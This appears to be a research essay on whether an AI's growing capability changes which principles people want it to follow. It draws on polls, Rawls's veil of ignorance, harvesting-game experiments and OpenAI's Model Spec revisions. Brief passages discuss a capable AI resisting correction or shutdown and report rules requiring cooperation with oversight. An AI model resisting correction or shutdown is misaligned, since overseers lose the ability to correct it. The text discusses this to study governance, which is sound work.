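Americans' views of AI have become more negative as AI has improved. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned outnumbered the excited by more than five to one, compared with about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021 (Roser, 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares the Pew survey with four others from 2026, all based on random samples, and finds more negative than positive views in every one.

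The direction of the trend is clear, but its size is less clear. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition with examples such as recognising speech. This wording may have sounded more harmless than "AI" does now. The ratio also changes a lot with small changes in the share of enthusiasts, because there are so few of them. If 12% had been more excited instead of 9%, the ratio would be 4.3 to one instead of 5.8.

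*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. As with the Swiss language regions, both groups were judging the same technology, so its capability alone can't explain the 22-point gap. Because this is a single poll, it doesn't show whether opinion has changed over time.

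Much else changed while AI became more capable. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mention that leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, that President Trump opposed one because of competition with China, and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults have grown more worried that AI will take jobs. Those who can't find work may blame AI whether or not it is the reason.

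If capability, news coverage, everyday use and political conflict all rise together, researchers can't tell from more years of polling which of them explains the falling approval, because each fits it about equally well. They would need a case where these factors did not all rise together, such as a large improvement that the media ignored, or a surge of coverage in a year when the technology did not improve.

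After years of rapid progress in AI, people still want a human to have the final say. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. People were generally open to AI taking on medical and administrative work if a human reviewed it. Most of the Swiss wanted a similar arrangement in both 2022 and 2023, when AI was far weaker. This counts against the idea that people will stop asking for human review once AI is good enough. Capability may still matter, because other changes could have cancelled out its effect.

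### Why use, forecasts and news have different effects

The fieldwork for the British experiment and the second Swiss survey overlapped by three days in July 2023. Britons who had just used ChatGPT wanted fewer limits on AI than those who hadn't, while the Swiss public wanted more human control than it had the year before. AI was equally capable in both cases, but people had learned about it in different ways.

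| Study | What differed between the groups | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 17 months of news, new products and personal use | Stronger demand for human control |
| Menon and Zhang | A forecast or none, and its date | More concern about jobs, same policy views |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Whether people used ChatGPT for three tasks | Warmer views of AI, more support for social policy |

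People who use ChatGPT to improve an email mainly learn how it can help them, while newspaper readers are more likely to learn how it harmed someone else, such as a lawyer who relied on a court case it invented. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) concludes from earlier research that awareness of specific dangers, such as misuse in surveillance or discrimination by automated systems, tends to raise support for regulation. The forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment gave people a date and a list of professions, which is less vivid than a personal success or a scandal.

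The questions also differed. Haslberger and colleagues asked whether AI does more good than harm, while Baumann and colleagues asked whether it should release prisoners. A person can believe AI does more good than harm and still want a judge to decide on parole.

Outside experiments, people who use AI a lot aren't always more positive about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future. These countries differ from poorer ones in more than AI use, including in their news media and the number of office jobs that AI could affect. So fear can be higher where use is heavier, even if using AI makes each person a little less afraid.

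Greater knowledge of AI has been linked to both optimism about it and support for regulating it. Among the Swedes surveyed by Fors Connolly and colleagues, those who rated their knowledge of AI highly had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics who expected little from AI, good or bad. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. Someone could hold both views if they expect AI to cure diseases and want strict rules for it because it is so powerful.

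A survey that describes a more capable AI is most like Menon and Zhang's forecasts, because people have to take the researcher's word for what the system can do. If their answers don't change, they may want the same thing from a stronger AI, or they may not have believed the description. Researchers can check whether respondents believed it by asking them how capable they think the AI is. They can also let people watch the AI work, as in the video-game version of the tree harvest, where people would see a stronger assistant bring in more trees.

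## Choosing principles without knowing how capable the AI will be

If the principle people want depends on what an AI can do, the one they choose for this year's system may not suit next year's. To deal with this, they could choose a single principle for systems of every strength, or a schedule that sets in advance which principle applies at which level of capability, such as "help the worst-off until the assistant can do 20 units of work, then collect as many trees as possible". Or they could choose a principle for the present system only, and choose again when a more capable system arrives.

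Anyone who picks a permanent principle or a schedule has to decide before knowing how capable the AI will turn out to be. Weidinger and colleagues hid each participant's field until after the choice. An experiment could recreate the uncertainty about capability by hiding the assistant's strength as well. Participants would see what each principle does with a weak, a medium and a strong assistant, but choose before learning which assistant they had.

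### Generations and savings in Rawls's theory

Rawls faced a similar problem, because principles of justice have to work in poor societies as well as rich ones. In *A Theory of Justice*, the people behind the veil don't know which generation they belong to or how developed their society is. Gabriel (2022) points out in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that this means they don't know their society's level of technology. They consider technology only later, when they work out what the principles require in a particular society.

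This matters when each generation decides how much to save for the next, because a rule of helping the worst-off works badly there. The earliest generations are usually the poorest, saving makes them poorer still, and later generations can't send anything back. A society that considered only its worst-off generation would therefore save nothing, and might never become rich enough to support just institutions.

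People who don't know which generation they belong to could still refuse to save for later ones. Rawls assumes that the choosers are all contemporaries, so they know that nothing they decide can change what their ancestors saved. He therefore also assumes that they care about their descendants, and requires them to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

Under the resulting rule, which Rawls calls the just savings principle, the required savings rate changes as a society develops. A poor society saves little, a richer one saves more because saving is less of a burden, and once just institutions are secure, people only have to maintain what they have. Rawls doesn't specify the rates.

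The priority Rawls gives to liberty also depends on a society's level of development. He holds that a society may not trade away basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, to become richer. But this priority holds only once conditions allow people to exercise these liberties effectively. Before that, a society may restrict them, but only as far as it must to reach those conditions.

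In both cases, people agree to the whole rule at the start, including the reason for each change, so they don't change their minds as their society develops. A rule for AI could work the same way. Suppose the four harvesters let a weak assistant enter a field against the holder's wishes when someone would otherwise go hungry. They could add that an assistant strong enough to feed everyone may never enter a field against the holder's wishes just to collect more. Under this rule, people would have more protection from a more capable AI, because the extra trees would no longer be worth the loss of control.

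But Rawls did not try to settle everything in advance. Gabriel notes that Rawls doubted anyone could fully list the basic liberties without knowing a society's "social, economic and technological" circumstances. Gabriel thinks AI's capacity for surveillance and manipulation may now justify adding a right to privacy. People who extend the list this way are making a new choice within limits they agreed on earlier.

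### One rule for three assistants

An example shows how hiding the AI's capability affects the choice of principle. The four fields again yield 2, 4, 8 and 10 trees without help. The assistant has 4, 10 or 60 units of effort, with equal probability, and each unit adds one tree in a poor field or 1.5 in a rich one. Each player's welfare grows with the square root of their harvest. The table shows the four players' combined welfare, so someone equally likely to hold any field would want the principle with the highest average in the last column.

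| Rule | Weak (4 units) | Medium (10 units) | Strong (60 units) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 10.44 | 11.64 | 17.48 | 13.19 |
| Maximising | 10.34 | 11.53 | 18.11 | 13.33 |
| Schedule: prioritarian if weak or medium, maximising if strong | 10.44 | 11.64 | 18.11 | 13.40 |
| Floor of 6 trees, then the total | 10.46 | 11.82 | 18.97 | 13.75 |

If people can choose only between the prioritarian and the maximising principle, they choose the maximising one, even though the prioritarian one is better with two of the three assistants. This is because the choice matters much more with the strong assistant, where the maximising principle is better by 0.63. With each of the other two, it is worse by only about 0.10. People would still choose it if they had a 15% chance of getting the strong assistant and equal chances of getting the other two. People who choose one principle for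 every capability level may therefore choose one that suits an assistant they will probably never have.

A maximin chooser, who picks the principle with the best worst case, makes the opposite mistake. The lowest possible harvest is 2 trees under the maximising principle and 4 under the prioritarian one, where the worst case is having the weak assistant. The chooser therefore picks the prioritarian principle without considering how much the strong assistant could add.

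The schedule beats both simple principles because it uses the better one at each level. But the poorest player's harvest drops abruptly at the switch point, which is best set at about 19 units with these numbers. An upgrade from 18 units to 20 would cut that harvest from 11 trees to 2. The poorest player would therefore have strong reason to oppose the upgrade or dispute the measurement, while players in rich fields would have strong reason to insist that the assistant had passed the switch point.

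The floor rule does best with all three assistants, and it has no such edge. Nobody who has reached 6 trees falls below that number, however strong the assistant becomes. Nobody has to measure the assistant's capability either, because the rule depends only on how many trees each player has. So people may not need a schedule if they can find a single rule that depends on the right facts. But a person who cares only about the number of trees still prefers the maximising principle at every level of capability.

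Hiding the AI's capability can't replace hiding people's positions. A player with a rich field gets more trees under the maximising principle however capable the assistant is, so that player would still be biased if only capability were hidden. Hiding capability would remove a different bias, which comes from expecting to have a stronger or weaker AI than others. A company that expects to own the strongest AI may favour rules that loosen as systems improve, while a competitor with a weaker system may want rules that tighten.

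### Fair selection when the system keeps changing

That second bias matters because, on Gabriel's account, how people select principles is part of what justifies them. In his 2020 article, Gabriel argued that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even a group that had found the true theory would be imposing its beliefs on everyone else by building it in. Gabriel proposed the veil of ignorance as one way to select fair principles.

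The 2022 essay applies Rawls's principles to AI that has become part of major institutions, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. Gabriel argues that the private goals of a company or a person can't justify using AI there. Those who build and deploy it need reasons that the public can accept, and they have a duty to test it first and explain its performance in non-technical terms.

The duty to justify a system publicly depends on how much the system affects people's lives, which isn't the same as its capability. Even a simple scoring formula needs a public justification if it decides who gets housing, while a chess program doesn't need one however well it plays. But a more capable system will often take over more decisions. If citizens accepted a bank's program as an aid to loan officers, the bank can't rely on that acceptance when a better version starts to decide most loans itself.

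Gabriel's standard can also become more demanding without any change in its wording. An AI system meets it only if the worst-off are as well off as they could be under any alternative design. When engineers find a design that is better for the worst-off, a system that met the standard last year may fail it. Gabriel also suggests that biased errors may be more objectionable in an AI than in a human official, because the AI has the potential to do better. A permanent principle can therefore require more as AI improves, if it compares a system with what is currently possible.

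### Systems that people can't picture

People may be unable to choose well for AI they have never seen. The Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey expected AGI to arrive before human-level AI, so they can't have understood either term as researchers do. Developers know much more, but they don't plan far ahead. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes writing the company's rules for models up to about three months in the future.

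Researchers can reduce the problem by describing what a system would do instead of calling it "superhuman". People don't need to understand how an assistant with 60 units of effort works to see that it could leave one player with 2 trees and another with 55. Such descriptions help with output and accuracy, which can be measured. They help much less with the range of tasks, because a very capable AI's most important feature may be an ability that nobody thought to describe. A schedule that covers ten times the present output is therefore easier to trust than one that covers every future system.

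Hiding the AI's capability might also seem unreasonable. The veil hides people's fields because one person's having a rich field gives everyone else no reason to accept a rule that favours it. But capability is relevant to what the AI should do, and people who ignore relevant facts usually choose worse. In the example, someone who must pick either the prioritarian or the maximising principle for all three assistants gets an average of at most 13.33, while someone who can see which assistant has arrived gets 13.40.

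But people can choose a rule without knowing how capable the AI will be, and still use that information when they apply the rule. Rawls lifts the veil of ignorance in stages, so the people who write a constitution know their society's resources and level of economic development, but not their own place in it. Similarly, someone who picks the schedule in the example loses nothing by not knowing the assistant's strength, because the schedule takes it into account later. The objection therefore has little force against a schedule, though it does count against a single crude principle.

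The likelihood of each capability level is a harder problem. The example treated the three assistants as equally likely, but nobody can confidently estimate these probabilities for real AI. When a small chance of a strong system can determine which principles people choose, people who agree on everything else may choose differently because they disagree about how likely that system is.

### Who sets the date

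Choosing again avoids most of this guesswork, because people can look at the system they are deciding about, but it also gives power to whoever sets the date. Suppose, as in the example, that people behind the veil would pick the prioritarian principle for any assistant below 19 units and the maximising one above that. A rich-field player who sets the date can delay the vote until the assistant passes 19 units, while a poor-field player would want to hold it early and make the result permanent.

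People can limit this power by agreeing in advance when to vote, for instance once a year and whenever a system passes an agreed test. They could also let a certain number of users demand a new vote. To set the timetable, they could apply Rawls's condition on saving and choose one that they would want people before them to have followed. Whoever runs the test would still have some of the power, particularly if a developer tests its own systems.

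A fixed timetable doesn't restore the veil, though, because by the second vote people know how the first rule treated them. In the second harvesting study, about a third of those who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil dropped it once it no longer served their interest. Repeated votes could therefore move a group away from its original principle even if the AI never improved, and an observer might wrongly attribute the change to the AI's capability.

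Choosing again also requires an AI that accepts new rules. If a strong system resisted correction, people would be stuck with the principles they chose first. People who want to keep revising the other principles therefore have a reason to permanently require the AI to let authorised people change its rules or shut it down.

### OpenAI's revision of October 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec is a practical example of choosing principles again. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞 that compares the versions, OpenAI published the first version in May 2024, five more in 2025 and two in 2026. The latest came out on 29 October, ten weeks after the previous one.

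OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models get smarter and do more consequential things, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. They can then use their judgement in cases that no instruction covers, provided they still respect what people intend and accept human oversight. The document now has five main parts: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

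The revision gave the model more room for judgement but also set a firmer limit on it. A new principle requires the model to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, even if it is confident that they are wrong. It also forbids the model from undermining human control of future models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the August version already ruled out trying to escape shutdown but had no separate principle on supporting oversight. The new principle is at "Root", the highest of the document's five levels of authority, so developers and users cannot override it.

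The principle of limiting and reporting side effects moved in the other direction, from Root to a level where users can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that change but finds the new document close to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines. He also quotes a passage that warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, or what a future society should choose. The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

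OpenAI mostly kept its principles and rewrote how the model should apply them, so this is only modest evidence that greater capability calls for different principles. Other things had changed besides capability. For example, OpenAI added guidance on context in response to the growing use of memories from past conversations, files and outside tools.

OpenAI's March 2026 article helps explain which rules become unnecessary as models become more capable. Some rules only compensate for a model's weaknesses, and these can expire when models no longer need them. For example, OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learned to do this in training. Other rules settle conflicts between values, and OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle those conflicts. Somebody has to make a new choice to change how an AI weighs one person's benefit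 against another's.

### What part the public had

The public's reported role in the October revision came after publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, writes that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Earlier comments may also have influenced the text, since OpenAI lists public feedback among the usual causes of changes, along with problems its staff notice and new safety policies. So OpenAI controls the timing, the options and the decision, with any employee able to propose a change and a group drawn from different parts of the company approving the final version.

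OpenAI gave the public a larger role in an earlier consultation. In 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, and the rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Staff used the disagreements to draft proposed changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

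Unlike people choosing behind the veil, participants in that exercise knew their own circumstances, and they judged individual answers without weighing one principle against another. They also saw answers from the models of the time, so they could not say whether a stronger system should behave differently. OpenAI added that it was less likely to adopt changes higher in its hierarchy, and the new principle on human oversight is at the top.

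Developers can involve the public earlier. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a process of choosing a population to consult, collecting principles from its members, and then training and evaluating a model on them. To use this process to choose principles again, a developer would have to repeat the consultation for each important increase in capability and ask people about the next system before finishing its rules.

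## An experiment that would vary capability and the veil together

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied an AI's capability while people chose the principle it should follow, with or without a veil of ignorance. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run, but it would need more participants than any of the harvesting studies had. A few existing experiments suggest how to design it and what could go wrong.

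### The closest existing studies

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues had people read a story in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. The nurse is either a human or a robot, and either obeys or respects the patient's wishes. In one version, the researchers also varied the nurse's competence. Some participants read that the nurse worked with great precision, and others that the nurse made constant mistakes. The researchers recruited 1,200 people for this version and analysed the answers of 981, who rated the nurse's behaviour from 1 to 7.

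Competence raised the ratings of nurses who respected the patient's wishes more than the ratings of nurses who used force, so people favoured respecting the patient more strongly when the nurse was competent. Laakasuo and colleagues describe their findings as robust to competence because people rated a robot that used force below a human who did the same, whether the nurses were competent (by 0.58 points) or incompetent (by 0.68). That description is accurate for the comparison between robots and humans, but not for the comparison between using force and respecting the patient's wishes, which is closer to a choice of principle.

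The study still can't show that capability changes the principle people want a robot to follow. The statistical result combines human and robot nurses, and the change was clearest for humans. People preferred an incompetent human to obey the doctor and a competent one to disobey, but their ratings of robots did not reverse. Participants also judged an action the nurse had already taken. If a robot constantly makes mistakes, its refusal to follow an order may look like another mistake.

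*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and Francis, 2025) later reported eight experiments with 5,837 people, but they too were mainly about how people judge an AI compared with a human.

### Four groups and three principles

The basic experiment has four groups. As in the original protocol, half of the participants choose behind the veil and half know their field. Within each of these halves, half get a weak assistant and half a strong one. The fields can again yield 2, 4, 8 and 10 trees without help, with each unit of the assistant's effort adding one tree in a poor field or two in a rich one. The weak assistant has 10 units of effort and the strong one has 60.

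Participants would choose one of three instructions: "Collect as many trees as possible", "Bring everyone up to 6 trees, then collect as many as possible", or "Help whoever has the fewest trees at the moment". The last is a new wording of the prioritarian instruction, needed because a strong assistant that helps those who were disadvantaged "at the start of the round" ends up leaving other players behind. The table shows the harvests in the four fields.

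| Instruction | Weak assistant | Total | Strong assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help whoever has the fewest | 8, 8, 8, 10 | 34 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 |
| Floor of 6, then the total | 6, 6, 12, 14 | 38 | 6, 6, 62, 64 | 138 |
| Collect as many as possible | 2, 4, 18, 20 | 44 | 2, 4, 68, 70 | 144 |

Without the floor rule, researchers could easily mistake someone who wants a floor for a supporter of one of the two original principles. With only those two to choose from, that person must give up either 38 trees of the total or the guarantee of 6 trees when the assistant is strong.

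Existing evidence on the two original principles also conflicts. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Bruner found that people shown various distributions of resources preferred the largest total to the best minimum, whereas most people behind the veil in the harvesting studies chose to help the worst-off. Adding a floor rule would show how many of the people who chose each principle would have preferred the floor rule. Weidinger and colleagues also suggest testing equality principles, such as spending equal time on everyone, but each added option leaves fewer people choosing any one of them.

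Participants should choose between the principles instead of rating each one separately. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people who rated principles from two sets one at a time showed no significant preference for either set. Factual accuracy ranked tenth of the 20 principles, although it had been an important reason for people's choices when they compared whole sets.

### Changing one part of capability at a time

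The two versions of the assistant differ only in output, which is 10 units in one and 60 in the other. Both have the same single task, follow their instruction exactly and make no mistakes.

To vary the assistant's skill relative to humans, researchers can keep it at 10 units and change the human it is compared with. One group reads that a trained human helper would manage 5 units in the same time, and another group reads that the human would manage 20. The harvests are the same, so any difference in people's choices must come from how the AI compares with a person.

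Autonomy can vary in a similar way. In one version, the assistant asks the group for approval before it enters a field, and in the other it goes straight in. Waiting takes time in a real-time game, so the assistant that asks would have to harvest slightly faster to bring in the same number of trees. The text could follow *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), in which participants read one of two matched sets of facts about Corion, an imaginary assistant that did calculations, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information. Only one set described Corion as autonomous.

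Describing an AI as more capable can also change what people believe about its motives. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments with 3,895 people in Britain. In one, participants read that a breakthrough had made an AI vastly more intelligent, where intelligence meant only the ability to achieve its goals, whatever they were. They then rated it about one standard deviation more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair. In another, people expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

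In the harvest, someone who reads about a "superintelligent" assistant might tell it to collect as many trees as possible because they trust it to look after the poor fields anyway. The researchers should therefore state how many trees the assistant can collect instead of calling it "superintelligent". After participants choose, the researchers can ask them how capable, trustworthy and dangerous they think the assistant is.

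Another problem with a vague description is that people can interpret it to suit themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a real choice between a donation that would protect one child from malaria and one that would provide vitamin A for seven children. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people were more likely to hand the decision over when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person. They also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly when the donation was real.

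A player who knows they have a rich field could similarly persuade themselves that a "powerful" assistant will find enough trees for everyone. Players behind the veil have less reason to do this. A vague description could therefore make the veil seem to matter more with a strong AI only because of wishful thinking in the control group.

### Separating the AI's strength from the money

If every tree pays 2p, the largest possible harvest is worth 40p with the weak assistant and £1.40 with the strong one. Any difference in results between the two could then be due to the money. Setting the same maximum bonus for both doesn't solve this, because each tree is then worth less with the strong assistant.

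The solution is to add a third version, in which the assistant is weak but each tree is worth 7p. The largest harvest is then also worth £1.40, and people give up similar amounts for their principles.

| Version | Richest field gives up by helping whoever has the fewest | Poorest field gives up by maximising the total |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, 2p a tree | 20p | 12p |
| Weak, 7p a tree | 70p | 42p |
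| Strong, 2p a tree | 90p | 46p |

If people's choices differ between the first two versions, money affects those choices. If their choices also differ between the second and third versions, the assistant's strength probably has a separate effect.

The bonuses should actually depend on the harvest, unlike in the original studies. With four real people in each group, researchers could let everyone choose, pick one choice at random to apply, and pay each player for their harvest. This would avoid the need for deception, although each choice would have only a one-in-four chance of being applied. Paying for the second round too would make it a stricter test of whether people keep to a principle against their own interest.

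### What each account predicts

The next table shows which instruction each kind of chooser would prefer behind the veil. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier harvest examples.

| Chooser | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average harvest | Collect as many as possible | Collect as many as possible |
| Maximin | Help whoever has the fewest | Help whoever has the fewest |
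| Committed to a floor of 6 | Floor | Floor |
| Logarithmic utility | Floor | Help whoever has the fewest |

Only the last of these choosers changes principle. A floor of 6 is about 63% of the average harvest under that rule when the assistant is weak but only 17% when it is strong, so it comes to seem too low. If the floor loses support to the prioritarian principle behind the veil, many people probably value trees in roughly this way. An experiment with only the two original principles would not detect this change, because this chooser would pick the prioritarian one both times.

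If people choose principles out of self-interest, a strong assistant should split the control group, who know their field, more sharply than a weak one. That would increase the veil's effect, as in the earlier example where it grew from 10 points to 20. If money is the whole explanation, the weak assistant at 7p a tree should produce nearly as sharp a split as the strong one at 2p.

The experiment needs a separate question about caution toward shared dangers, because the basic game contains no danger. Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance of destroying all four harvests. It can remove the danger by checking every step, but this reduces each player's harvest by a tenth. Someone who wants the highest average harvest will refuse the checks, since a 95% chance of the full harvest averages more than a guaranteed 90% of it. A maximin chooser will want the checks because they rule out the worst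 outcome.

Every player has the same share at stake, so a stronger assistant may increase support for the checks about as much in the control group as behind the veil. Researchers would have to state the 5% chance of disaster in both versions, or people might assume that a stronger assistant is more likely to cause one.

### How many participants it would take

Researchers usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

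Suppose about half of each group chooses the prioritarian principle. With n people in a group, the variance of that share is 0.25/n. A comparison of two groups adds two of these variances, and an interaction, which is a difference between two differences, adds four. The numbers needed in each group are therefore:

- for a difference d between two groups, n = 2.8² × 0.5 / d²
- for an interaction d across four groups, n = 2.8² × 1 / d²

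Detecting a 25-point difference between two groups requires about 63 people in each. Detecting a 10-point interaction, as in the self-interest example, requires about 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in all. That is four times the total of 784 needed to detect a 10-point difference between two groups.

The five original harvesting studies recruited 2,508 people in total, and the largest recruited 891. About 16% failed the comprehension test. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 3,740 people to have the required 3,136 left after exclusions. The version with the weak assistant at 7p a tree adds two groups, one behind the veil and one control, which raises that required number to 4,704.

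A smaller experiment could easily miss the interaction. Study 2 had 776 people left after exclusions, or 194 in each of four groups, which is only enough to detect an interaction of about 20 points or more. With 3,136 people, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 7 points either way, so even a result of zero would be evidence against an interaction larger than that.

Adding autonomy and skill relative to humans to the basic design increases the number of groups from four to 16. The same 3,136 participants can be spread across them, with 196 in each group. To test whether the veil interacts with autonomy, for example, researchers would combine the groups that differ only in output or skill, which again leaves four sets of 784. Detecting a 10-point three-way interaction, such as the veil's effect growing with output only when the AI acts alone, would take four times as many people,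 or 12,544.

AI models could play the participants at lower cost, but they might miss the interaction. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* reports that groups of AI agents favoured the floor rule, as human groups did, but agreed on it much more uniformly. It also cites work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with AI. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the effects of single factors, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, the kind of effect this experiment needs to measure. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), which compared descriptions of "human-level" and "superhuman" AI, also used simulated people and recommends following such work with a study of real people.

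### An interaction that depends on the scale

Researchers can reach different conclusions about whether the veil's effect changes with the AI's capability, depending on whether they compare percentages or odds. The figures in this invented example are the shares of participants who choose the prioritarian principle.

| Assistant | Control | Veil | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 3 |
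| Strong | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 3 |

The veil's effect is 10 percentage points smaller with the strong assistant, but the odds ratio is the same. The odds triple with both assistants, from 1 to 3 with the weak one and from 3 to 9 with the strong one. If the shares with the strong assistant were instead 70% and 95%, the effect would be 25 points with both assistants, but the odds ratio would be 3 with the weak one and about 8 with the strong one.

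This matters because Weidinger and colleagues analysed choices with logistic regression, which compares odds. If a new study used the same method and got the results in the table, it would correctly report no interaction, and a newspaper that compared the percentages would also be correct to report that the veil matters less for powerful AI.

An interaction appears on either scale when the effect changes direction. In study 2, the veil raised the share who kept the prioritarian principle against their own interest from 30% to 66%, but lowered the share who kept the maximising principle from 33% to 29%. The corresponding odds ratios are about 4.5 and 0.8, one above 1 and the other below it.

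Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data. Percentages suit this question better because they show how many more people would choose a principle, and the prediction from self-interest is about how many players change sides. The sample sizes above also assume percentages.

### From four fields to a whole society

The harvesting game is a reasonable test of whether people choose differently when an AI has more to share out, but a much weaker test of what they would want from an AI that could put millions out of work or influence elections. An assistant that can do six times as much work still has no power over the players, and nobody has to live with the result after the game ends.

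Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that scholars disagree about what belongs to it. Some include only institutions that can legally coerce people, which leaves out private companies. Others go by how profoundly an institution affects people, so a company's AI could become part of the basic structure as its influence grows. Greater capability might then determine whether Rawls's principles apply to the AI at all, and the experiment could not reproduce that change by increasing the number of extra trees.

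A survey can describe such systems directly. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China each chose between AI systems with different traits in a medical, financial or educational setting. Researchers could replace these settings with three levels of capability, such as an AI that advises one clinic, one that runs a hospital and one that allocates a country's health budget. Since these systems also differ in how many people they affect, a second version should keep the hospital fixed and vary only how well the AI runs it. To add a veil, researchers could tell only half of the respondents which patient they are.

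The answers would be hypothetical, and many respondents know little about what AI can do. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of US adults could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately judge its ability to avoid being shut down.

A citizens' panel gives people time to learn about these abilities and discuss them. Its members can also propose principles that researchers didn't think of, or say at what level they would set a floor and why. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* describes how users of AI models stated the norms they wanted, deliberated, took part in a governance process and gave exit interviews. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions through votes recorded by software.) Researchers could ask some panels to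 consider a weak system and others a strong one.

Panels can't replace the large experiment, though. People who deliberate together influence each other, so a panel of 18 provides much less information than 18 separate participants. If the members of each panel always agreed in the end, each panel would count as only one observation, and detecting a 10-point interaction would take thousands of panels. Panels would be more useful before the experiment, to find out which principles to include, and afterwards, to ask people why a stronger AI did or didn't change their minds.
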